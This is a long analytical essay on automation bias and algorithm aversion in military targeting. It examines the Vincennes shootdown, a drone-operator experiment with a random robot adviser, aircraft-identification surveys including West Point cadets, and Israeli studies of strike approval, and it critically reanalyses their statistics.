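Knowing an automated system well does not necessarily help people supervise it. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and reported in an email, which Kahn and colleagues quote, that he had missed motorway exits because he was busy with messages and calls. He knew he was supposed to be watching the road. This is only an anecdote about a car, but McNeill had the same task as a Patriot operator, which was to monitor a system that rarely required intervention.

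Too much work also makes people check less, because they run out of time. Automation can take an operator from boredom to overload within seconds if it handles the easy part of a task and hands back control when the task becomes hard. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off over the Atlantic. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, faced many alarms at once and stalled the aircraft. A drone crew might face something similar if their software tracked a convoy for six hours and its confidence in the identification fell just as the vehicles reached a town.

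Reducing the workload therefore solves only part of the problem. Halving the number of recommendations helps a crew who get 40 an hour and have too little time to check them, but a crew who get one a week need some other reason to keep looking. The Army could, for example, give them a reason by adding simulated targets, though crews would have to be certain never to confuse a simulation with a real engagement.

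### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues contrast this with Patriot, whose crews the Army had biased towards trusting the machine. The Navy taught crews using its Aegis combat system to rely on their own judgment and remember that equipment fails. By the researchers' account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

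The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of this. The crew ignored correct data, but they did not override a correct identification, because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. The ship's tapes show that Aegis recorded the climb correctly, along with the code from the airliner's transponder. That code did not establish that the aircraft was civilian, since military aircraft could send the same kind. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft and left that to people. An operator had entered the contact as "unknown-assumed enemy" almost as soon as it appeared.

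The equipment also helped mislead them. The sailor who supervised identification selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The device that read transponder codes did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14 fighter, and from then on several colleagues were convinced that one was coming.

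The reports of the airliner's altitude were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away, when another sailor began calling out that it was descending. But it was climbing, and was at 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. An air controller later remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators found was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on a display in front of him, but he did not check it and passed on what the sailors were shouting. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown equipment about the room. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of the threat. Navy medical specialists thought that the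 crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. Even with eight hours, analysts made a similar mistake with the white Corolla in Kabul.

A later explanation gives the computer a larger role. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the then director of the Navy's history command, describes a confusion over track numbers. Aegis had labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

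The inquiry had ruled out one kind of mix-up over track numbers and never satisfactorily explained the false reports, but its timeline gives Cox some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes crew later reported the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380 knots. If Cox is right, the crew were misled partly because they trusted a number on the screen.

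Overtrust in Aegis may have mattered on another ship as well. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was nearby with less advanced radar, correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. Its findings on blame were the US military's judgment of its own officers, and Cox notes that the first public version omitted that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The recorded flight data are much harder to dispute. They make Vincennes a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the officer who passed on the false report had believed his colleagues without checking for himself and had not rejected the machine's advice.

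### Remedies

The inquiry recommended that Aegis be able to show altitude on the large screens the captain watched, and that the transponder reader follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. Crowe also suggested that the display simply show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Any of these changes would have made the error easier to catch without requiring people to be more vigilant. However, engineers usually learn what needs fixing only after an accident.

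Other remedies use cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people work on a problem before accepting an answer. For example, an analyst might have to write down what they think the truck is, and why, before seeing the software's label.

Suppose the analyst and the software each misjudge 100 trucks in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong about only ten trucks and disagree about 180, which someone will have to examine again. But the analyst and the software often look at the same blurred image. If that leads them to share half their errors, they will both be wrong about 50 trucks, and their agreement will make a false identification look well supported. Comparing their judgments works best when the analyst has evidence that the software lacks, such as a report from someone on the ground.

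Deciding first also takes time, so it is impossible against a ballistic missile and difficult against a target that is about to move. A person who has committed to an answer may also defend it. On the USS Vincennes, crew members decided early that the contact was an F-14 and did not change their minds, even though their screens showed its correct altitude.

Giving advice only on request would keep the software from influencing the analyst unprompted, but people who are confident and wrong see no reason to ask. The air warfare officer on the Vincennes, for example, could have found the correct altitude by looking down. It might be better for the software to alert the analyst only when its assessment conflicts with theirs. These alerts would have to be rare enough that people did not learn to dismiss them.

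When operators are told how reliable the machine is, much depends on which figure they get. For the same war, they could be told that one friendly aircraft was lost in 20,000 sorties or that two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong. The second figure combines two types of alarm. Nine of the ten targets that Patriot classified as ballistic missiles and engaged were real, but the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A single case can't establish an error rate, but an operator would want to know that one type of alarm had a much weaker record than the other. Software can also show the reasons for its advice, which researchers have tried with Israeli soldiers.

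Aircraft makers have had to decide when the machine may overrule the person. Airbus builds hard limits into its airliners, which prevent pilots from flying in ways that would break the aircraft or lose control of it. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit. Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to the crew. In a drone, a hard limit might prevent the crew from releasing a weapon at any place on the no-strike list. It would work even if the crew were exhausted, but only if the list was accurate and complete.

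Some researchers would like the level of automation to rise and fall with conditions. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system who spend an hour assessing the proportionality of a cyber attack on an air defence network. In their model, the authority of the AI system changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

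With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, this gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. Shared awareness and uncertainty cancel out, so trust alone drives the initial increase in the machine's authority. That is sensible if the officer's trust is well calibrated, as it is meant to be in the model. But an army that measured only how much its operators trusted the machine would have given Patriot more authority in 2003. In the simulation, trust later collapses and the AI system abruptly loses its authority, which would leave a real officer in much the same position as the Air France pilots. The result follows from the equations and can't show how officers would behave.

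After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, using scenarios based on the two losses. Hawley welcomes this but says that training had not become substantially longer by 2017. The Defense Science Board had also asked for exercises with events that crews weren't told about in advance. These seem particularly useful, because crews who know that a drill contains an error will look harder for it than they would on an ordinary shift.

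Experiments can't easily show which of these remedies would work for drone crews. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments on teams of people and AI systems and sorts them into five types. In one experiment, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI system photographed targets from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that results transfer reliably from one type of team to another. They also distinguish teams that form for a single event from those that last. This matters for drone crews because the Army's excessive trust in Patriot grew over the 12 years between two wars, which a laboratory session can't reproduce.

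Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, starts from long working relationships and proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems somewhat as a handler treats a dog. A handler doesn't need to know how the dog's brain works, but learns from experience what that particular dog does well and when it becomes unreliable. The handler also remains responsible for what the dog does. Wood separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A system that often withholds strikes because civilians are nearby may look unreliable to someone who counts only destroyed targets, yet deserve more trust.

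His argument is philosophical and he offers no data on operators. It suggests that crews who train for months with one system might catch more of its errors than crews who rotate between systems, which an air force could test. Long familiarity with Patriot produced complacency, which gives some reason to doubt this. A drone crew may also never learn that they hit the wrong truck, whereas a dog's handler can usually see its mistakes.

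Software can also change overnight. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing added flight-control software without properly explaining it to pilots. The pilots' experience of earlier 737s had not prepared them for it. A drone unit that adopted Wood's approach would need to retrain with its targeting software after every major update, as a handler would with a new dog.

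## How often do people accept a machine's wrong identification of a target?

Armed forces can rarely count how often their operators accept a machine's wrong identification, because a strike on the wrong truck may stay recorded as a success. Experimenters can count these errors because they choose the targets and know the right answers.

Two research teams in the United States have measured how often people accept a machine's identification of a target over their own, and their results look very different. In one experiment, American adults changed their identification in 67 per cent of the cases in which a robot contradicted them. In the other, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials. Part of the gap exists because the researchers counted different things. Much of the rest may come from how well the participants could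 do the task without help.

### A drone operator with a random adviser

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places, some occupied by enemies and the rest by civilian allies. At each place, the participant saw a series of eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. Four had a tick, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning allies. One of the middle four photographs in the series then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen while the participant tried to remember which symbol it had carried.

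The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, the participant either fired a missile or withdrew, and got no feedback on whether they had been right.

The researchers programmed the robot to agree with the participant in half of the trials and disagree in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not know that the robot's answers were unrelated to the photographs, and deceiving them in this way raises ethical questions.

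To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent by always withdrawing.

In the first experiment, 135 university students worked either with a life-size humanoid robot in the room or with a projection of the same robot. In the second, 423 American adults did the task online with one of three virtual robots.

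| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Identifications changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

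After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. A random adviser can cause this even without being biased towards wrong answers. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time is also right in about 65 per cent of the trials in which a random adviser disagrees, so switching usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A person who always switched would be right in only 35 per cent of those trials.

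According to UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure fits only the trials in which the robot disagreed, where final accuracy averaged 48 per cent across the two experiments. In the other half of the trials, nearly everyone kept their answer and accuracy hardly changed. If first answers were equally accurate in both halves, final accuracy over all 12 trials was about 63 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the online participants. Accuracy still fell seriously for the online group, but it fell much less for the students than the press release suggests.

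UC Merced also reported that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper's figure is a share of trials, not of people. Each person faced six disagreements with the robot, so an average of two-thirds could mean that everyone gave way four times, or that two-thirds of the participants gave way every time and the rest never did. An air force could address the second problem by screening out people who always give way, but the first would need a different remedy because everyone would share the habit.

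Holbrook and colleagues report that, in both experiments, participants were less likely to abandon a first answer if it was right. The students' percentages fit this finding, because they imply that students gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The online group's percentages imply the opposite pattern, with about 70 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones given up. This calculation assumes that first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in all trials, and the researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences between people, which may explain the discrepancy. Unless it is explained, it is safer to rely on the finding for the students only.

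### Did the robot have to seem human?

The students deferred to the projected robot as readily as to the one in the room. Online, the researchers compared an animated humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke in the same voice, and the same box when it only displayed its identification as text. Participants changed their own identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the speaking box and 65.1 per cent with the text-only box. Conversation seems to have made the machine slightly more persuasive, while a face and gestures had no measurable effect.

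The text-only box is the closest of the three to real targeting software, which typically puts a label on a screen. Even there, people gave way about two-thirds of the time. Designers could remove every humanlike touch from a targeting system and expect to gain only a few percentage points. (That might still be worth doing in a system that proposes thousands of targets.)

### Was it overtrust?

The robot's advice was worthless, so any reliance on it was overtrust when judged by its actual reliability, but it is less clear that the participants reasoned badly.

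Suppose a participant is 55 per cent sure that a photograph carried the ally symbol, and believes that the robot gets 70 per cent of photographs right. The robot answers "enemy". One possibility is that the participant is right and the robot wrong, which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165. The other is that the participant is wrong and the robot right, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the first answer was right:

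0.165 / (0.165 + 0.315) = 0.34.

The participant should now think "enemy" about twice as likely as "ally", and should switch. More generally, if the robot is equally good at recognising allies and enemies and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the person should switch whenever they think the robot's accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer. If the participant had known that the robot was guessing, the same formula would have left their confidence at 0.55.

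The participants' behavior roughly matched this rule. Students who kept their first answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 "good". Those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves switched more often. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

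The confidence scores can't be put into the formula directly. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so a score of 55 does not mean a 55 per cent chance of being right. Students whose confidence in their first answers averaged 55 got 72 per cent of those answers right. If they had known how accurate their memories were, they would have needed to think the robot more than 72 per cent accurate before accepting its answer over their own.

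So people's main error was misjudging reliability, and they had little chance to correct it. In its scripted introduction, the robot said that it could be wrong but that it was programmed to process this kind of image. During the students' practice trial, it agreed with them. After that, they got no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's.

The participant in the example should expect the robot to disagree with probability 0.165 + 0.315 = 0.48, or on almost six trials in 12. Six disagreements would therefore have given that person no reason for suspicion, although Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might reasonably have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed half of the time.

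The symbol had disappeared, so participants could check the robot's identification only against their memory, and this is not a clear case of automation bias either. Telling an analyst to look harder might help when the evidence is still on the screen, but these participants would have needed to know how often the robot had been right.

The researchers did not include a group who knew that record, so the experiment can't show whether people can disregard advice that they know to be random. Many readers will take the word "overtrust" to make the stronger claim that they can't. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether participants would have deferred as much to another person.

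When the robot agreed with the participant, average confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although the agreement carried no information. An officer whose rules require "near certainty" could therefore reach that level of confidence because a machine happened to make the same mistake.

### Advice to fire and advice to hold back

When deciding whether to fire, participants were more likely to go against their first identification if it was "enemy" than if it was "ally". The odds were more than twice as high in the researchers' statistical models. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reluctant to simulate killing. They suggest that real operators might also resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold back.

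That seems plausible, and the rules of a real strike should strengthen the effect. In the experiment, sparing an enemy and killing an ally both lead to innocent deaths. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it makes sense to fire at anything more likely than not to be an enemy. The earlier threshold model treated killing a civilian as a much worse mistake than sparing an enemy, and required a crew to be 80 per cent sure before firing, even with no bystanders.

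The participant who first thought "ally" and then heard "enemy" from a robot they believed to be 70 per cent accurate is now 66 per cent sure of an enemy. They would fire in the experiment, but a crew with an 80 per cent threshold would not. If that crew were 90 per cent sure of an enemy and the same robot said "ally", their probability would fall to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent, and they should hold fire. With a strict threshold, moderate trust in a machine therefore prevents more strikes than it causes.

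The protection weakens if the crew think the machine is very accurate. A crew who are 45 per cent sure they are looking at an enemy, and who believe the software is 95 per cent accurate, would become 94 per cent sure after it identifies the target as an enemy, and would fire. The experiment can't show how many civilians would die this way, because its participants followed a different rule about when to shoot.

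### Answering first did not prevent switching

The drone experiment included a form of cognitive forcing. Participants could study the unmarked photograph for as long as they liked, and they recorded an answer and a confidence rating before the robot gave its answer. They still changed their answer in most cases where the robot disagreed.

Holbrook and colleagues nonetheless suggest having people deliberate before they see the advice, or giving advice only on request, because such procedures reduced overreliance in an earlier study of meal planning. Deliberation probably helps more when people can re-examine the evidence. A meal planner can check the ingredients again, and a drone analyst can often replay the video, but participants in this experiment could not look again at a symbol shown for 650 milliseconds. The experiment also had no group who saw the robot's answer first. People in such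 a group might have followed it even more often, so committing to an answer before seeing the robot's may have helped somewhat.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China, they surveyed only city dwellers. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could check the answer themselves, using a guide to features such as the shape of the tail. The study also included a human adviser.

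Each respondent did five practice rounds without time pressure and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. A computer algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the respondent could keep or change their answer, except in about one round in nine, when there was no advice and no chance to change. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing, but the advice was right half the time under both descriptions.

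Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone experiment, which cover only disagreements. Advice that is right at random half of the time will contradict a person in about half of the rounds, however skilled they are. If respondents almost never changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, as in the drone experiment, then they changed their answer in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

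People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was fully tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn think people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to be better than a half-trained person. Much of the switching in the drone experiment might therefore also have happened with a human partner.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. This difference is consistent with Bayes' rule, because people who know they are good at a task need a more accurate adviser to justify changing their answer.

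The study's main result is that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch after an algorithm's advice. The researchers measured background with questions about people's knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers connect this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

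The curve is weaker evidence about good judgment than it seems. It counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a low rate of switching might reflect excessive caution. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index with a maximum near 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

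A chart in the appendix gives more direct evidence of judgment. It divides the cases where people changed their answer after contradictory advice into those that corrected a mistake and those that introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of corrections rose with their background in AI, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. If people accepted advice indiscriminately, the share of corrections would match the share of their first answers that were wrong. A share of nearly 70 per cent suggests that those with the most background in AI could partly tell good advice from bad, unless their first answers were also unusually poor.

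### Cadets and the public

To see whether soldiers would do better, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which every respondent could have found the right answer by comparing the aircraft with the guide. The public followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 per cent), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent).

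These percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include trials in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers modelled the trials with wrong advice separately, they estimated rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, about twice as high. Even these rates understate the effect, because they include respondents whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, the rates can be converted into figures comparable with those from the drone experiment.

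| Wrong advice followed, as a share of | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| all easier trials with an algorithm's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| trials in which that advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 35% | 11% |

By the same kind of estimate, the students in the drone experiment gave up 53 per cent of their right answers. The original contrast between 67 and 3.9 per cent therefore shrinks to about 53 and 11 per cent. The difference is still large, but one task tested memory for a briefly shown symbol, while the other let people compare an aircraft with a written guide.

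The cadets also changed their answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as fully tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Among the public, this description made almost no difference. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person did not significantly affect either group.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the description as a sign of calibrated trust. In this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, so the cadets were trusting a statement about testing. Relying on such statements is sensible if they are honest and the tests resemble the conditions of use, but it could easily mislead someone if the army used a system in a different country from the one where it passed its tests.

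### The figure for algorithm aversion

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of such rejection, called algorithm aversion, was 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. If these findings were correct, rejecting correct advice would be a much bigger problem than accepting wrong advice, and West Point's training would have done nothing to reduce it.

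The percentages seem to cover every easier trial with an algorithm's advice, including those in which it agreed with the respondent. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer, but the figures almost certainly don't match that description. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and an algorithm's advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 easier trials with advice, and the paper's figure is 1,592. For the cadets, the expected total is 524 and the paper's figure is 516. Trials with a contradiction should number only about half as many.

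The algorithm would have been right in about 796 of the public's 1,592 trials. The paper reports 718 cases of aversion, which would mean that people rejected correct advice about 90 per cent of the time. But they could reject it only if their first answer was wrong, and even if they had been guessing, that would have happened in only about 400 of those 796 trials.

The cadets' figure is even harder to believe. They would have received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the paper reports 229 cases of aversion. But they got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, which suggests that perhaps only 60 of their 258 first answers were wrong.

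The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who gave the right answer, heard the algorithm confirm it, and kept it. The paper seems to record these people as averse to the algorithm's advice, even though they accepted it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, that people may keep an answer more out of confidence in it than distrust of the machine. But the miscounting, if real, is a larger problem, because the 45 per cent would then not measure aversion at all. The similar figures for cadets and civilians would not show that the two groups are equally averse, and the paper's claim that aversion is more common than automation bias would have no support.

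The researchers could easily fix this by counting only trials in which the first answer was wrong and the algorithm was right. The earlier paper's appendix already used such trials to identify successful corrections.

The paper contains a second discrepancy, in how often people changed their answers. Its summary tables give 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the table figures only to about 20 and 12 per cent. Counting only the easier rounds would not halve them either, because Horowitz and Kahn found that difficulty changed the switching rate by only three or four percentage points. The lower figures might include only switches to a wrong answer, but that is a guess. The cadets switched roughly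 40 per cent less often than the public in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

### How much of the difference is due to West Point?

The paper's firmest result is that the cadets followed wrong advice less often. It does not depend on the measure of aversion, which looks faulty, and it holds in a statistical model that adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. But the groups also differed in other ways.

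The members of the public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. But they also write that greater exposure to AI since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. If that exposure could affect the scores, it could also have made people more aware that algorithms make mistakes.

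The cadets attended an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country. Comparing the cadets with young Americans who did the task in the same year would remove both problems, but the existing survey probably includes too few such people.

A more serious difference is that the cadets were more skilled, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent. People should give way only to an adviser they think is more accurate than they are, which for someone at 52 per cent is almost any adviser. Even if both groups had the same opinion of the algorithm, the cadets would therefore give way less often and look less biased.

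The adjustment for practice scores deals with only part of this. Five rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well, since someone who is right 60 per cent of the time could easily score two or five out of five. Luck would account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the public's scores. Adjusting for such a noisy measure leaves much of the real difference in skill in the comparison.

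The public's 52 per cent is also suspiciously low, since they had a guide, a clear picture and no time limit, and guessing would have scored about 50. Some may have misunderstood the task or clicked through it. Someone who gave both answers at random would be right at first in half of the trials, and would then switch to the wrong answer in half of those. When the advice was wrong, the researchers would count each such switch as following it, so that person would appear to follow wrong advice 25 per cent of the time, more than the public's actual 18.2. Inattention could therefore have produced a good share of what looks like automation bias. The director of their course had invited the cadets to take part, so they may simply have tried harder.

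These doubts matter because the result was soon reported as an effect of training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reported in May 2026 that the academy's efforts "seemed to work". West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may well help, but the researchers did not test cadets before and after a course or compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The academy also selects its students, who might have done better than the public before any training. Kahn and colleagues concede that they can't prove training was the cause.

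Most people who review targets have not spent years at West Point. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An army could measure the effect of training by giving an AI course to a random half of a year's recruits and then setting all of them the same task. It would also need to tell the recruits how accurate they and the software were, to distinguish those who distrusted the software from those who were confident in their own judgment.

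## Do soldiers weigh civilian harm differently when a machine recommends the strike?

Even when a crew correctly identifies a truck carrying a rocket launcher, it must still decide whether destroying the truck justifies the probable deaths of people nearby. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments never had to make that judgment. Studies of military personnel in Israel, Australia and the United States come closer to real decisions about force, but only the Israeli study compared how soldiers respond to software and to human officers when civilians are at risk.

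### Two experiments with Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, ran them with the political scientist Michael Gross and the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler. They built a close replica of a real decision support system for targeting and asked participants to judge possible strikes. Some participants received intelligence from the software and others from human intelligence officers.

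Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars often take this bias for granted and overlook research in which people resist machines when the stakes are high, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

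The West Point study's main strengths are its size and its participants. It had 236 cadets, while most of the other evidence on machine advice about targets comes from civilians. The strikes were simulated, but the participants belonged to an army that uses such software in war.

The researchers also tested "explainable AI", software that shows people some of the reasons for its output. According to Shereshevsky, the gap between the two groups disappeared when people received more detailed information. The paper's abstract reports only that explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

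According to a reader's comment under Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), both experiments compared software with human analysts, and the second also gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike. If explanations appeared only in the second experiment, researchers would have to infer their effect by comparing the two experiments, and any other difference between them could have contributed to the result.

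The same reader reports that approval of strikes was higher among people who were vengeful towards the adversary, male or politically conservative. How certain people were of their decisions varied with their technological literacy. These traits concern approval in general, so they don't explain why people preferred human officers. They do suggest that two people with the same evidence may decide differently for reasons that have little to do with the target. In the threshold model, a vengeful officer might give less weight to civilian deaths or more to an enemy's death, and would then fire on weaker evidence.

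### Less trust in the machine, or more concern for civilians?

The main result could mean that soldiers give civilian deaths more weight when software recommends the strike. It could also mean that they give those deaths the same weight but are slightly less sure that the software has found a real target.

The threshold model shows how a soldier's lower trust in software can change the decision only when civilians are at risk. With the values used earlier, a crew had to be 80 per cent sure of a target with no bystanders and 90 per cent sure with some. Suppose a soldier thinks an identification is 92 per cent likely to be right if it comes from a human officer and 87 per cent likely if it comes from software, whether or not bystanders are present. The soldier would approve both strikes if nobody was nearby, but only the strike based on the officer's identification if there were bystanders.

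Explanations could work the same way. If the source data raise the soldier's confidence in the software's identification from 87 to 91 per cent, the soldier now approves both strikes. The gap has closed even though the soldier cares about the bystanders as much as before.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities by asking participants how likely the target is to be genuine before asking whether to strike. They could also tell everyone that an independent team had confirmed both the target and the estimate of civilian deaths. If soldiers still approved fewer strikes recommended by the software, that would be better evidence that they weigh the deaths themselves differently.

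It is also unclear whether the soldiers were making a mistake. If human officers identify targets more accurately than the software, approving fewer of the software's proposals is calibrated trust rather than algorithm aversion.

You can't tell how well people choose from their approval rate. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed strikes have sound targets and 20 are mistakes, and soldiers approve 45 of the 100. About nine of the approved strikes would be mistakes if the soldiers chose at random, but perhaps only two if they examined each case carefully. The approval rate would be 45 per cent either way.

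For the same reason, it isn't enough to show that explanations make people more willing to approve a recommended strike. An explanation helps if it lets a soldier notice that the intercepted call came from a different house, but does harm if it only makes a wrong recommendation look well researched. The most informative test would include some cases in which the source data contradict the recommendation, and count how often people notice the contradiction.

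### Aversion or restraint?

A soldier who rejects a machine's proposal to strike may distrust the machine, or may not want to kill anyone on the evidence available. The Israeli study addresses the simplest version of this problem by comparing approval of proposals from a machine and from human officers. General reluctance to strike would lower approval of both, so it can't by itself explain a gap between the two groups.

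But software might also make people more cautious about the whole decision. They may worry that nobody has thought about the case properly, or that they alone will be responsible if it goes wrong. They would then approve fewer strikes even if they had no particular resistance to the machine's advice. To distinguish this caution from aversion to the machine, researchers need a machine that sometimes advises against striking.

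Suppose that, without advice, half of a group of soldiers would strike in an ambiguous case. The invented figures below give the share who would strike after advice from a human officer or a machine.

| Advice | Human officer | Machine, if soldiers discount its advice | Machine, if its involvement makes soldiers cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Hold fire | 35% | 45% | 25% |

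When soldiers decline a strike that a machine recommends, they may distrust the machine or be cautious about using force, and their decision alone doesn't show which. Advice to hold fire would distinguish the two explanations. Soldiers who distrust the machine would launch more strikes than if an officer had given the same warning, and some civilians would die because the warning was disregarded, whereas cautious soldiers would launch fewer strikes.

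Shereshevsky describes the Israeli result only in terms of approving strikes. Other studies included something like advice to hold fire. In the drone experiment, the robot sometimes identified a place as allied, but there was no human adviser for comparison. The nine-country aircraft survey and the West Point study that followed it had both human and machine advisers, who could identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. This is close to the comparison needed, but participants did not have to weigh a target against bystanders. A new experiment could test aversion and restraint directly by adding advice to hold fire to the Israeli design and varying the expected civilian deaths.

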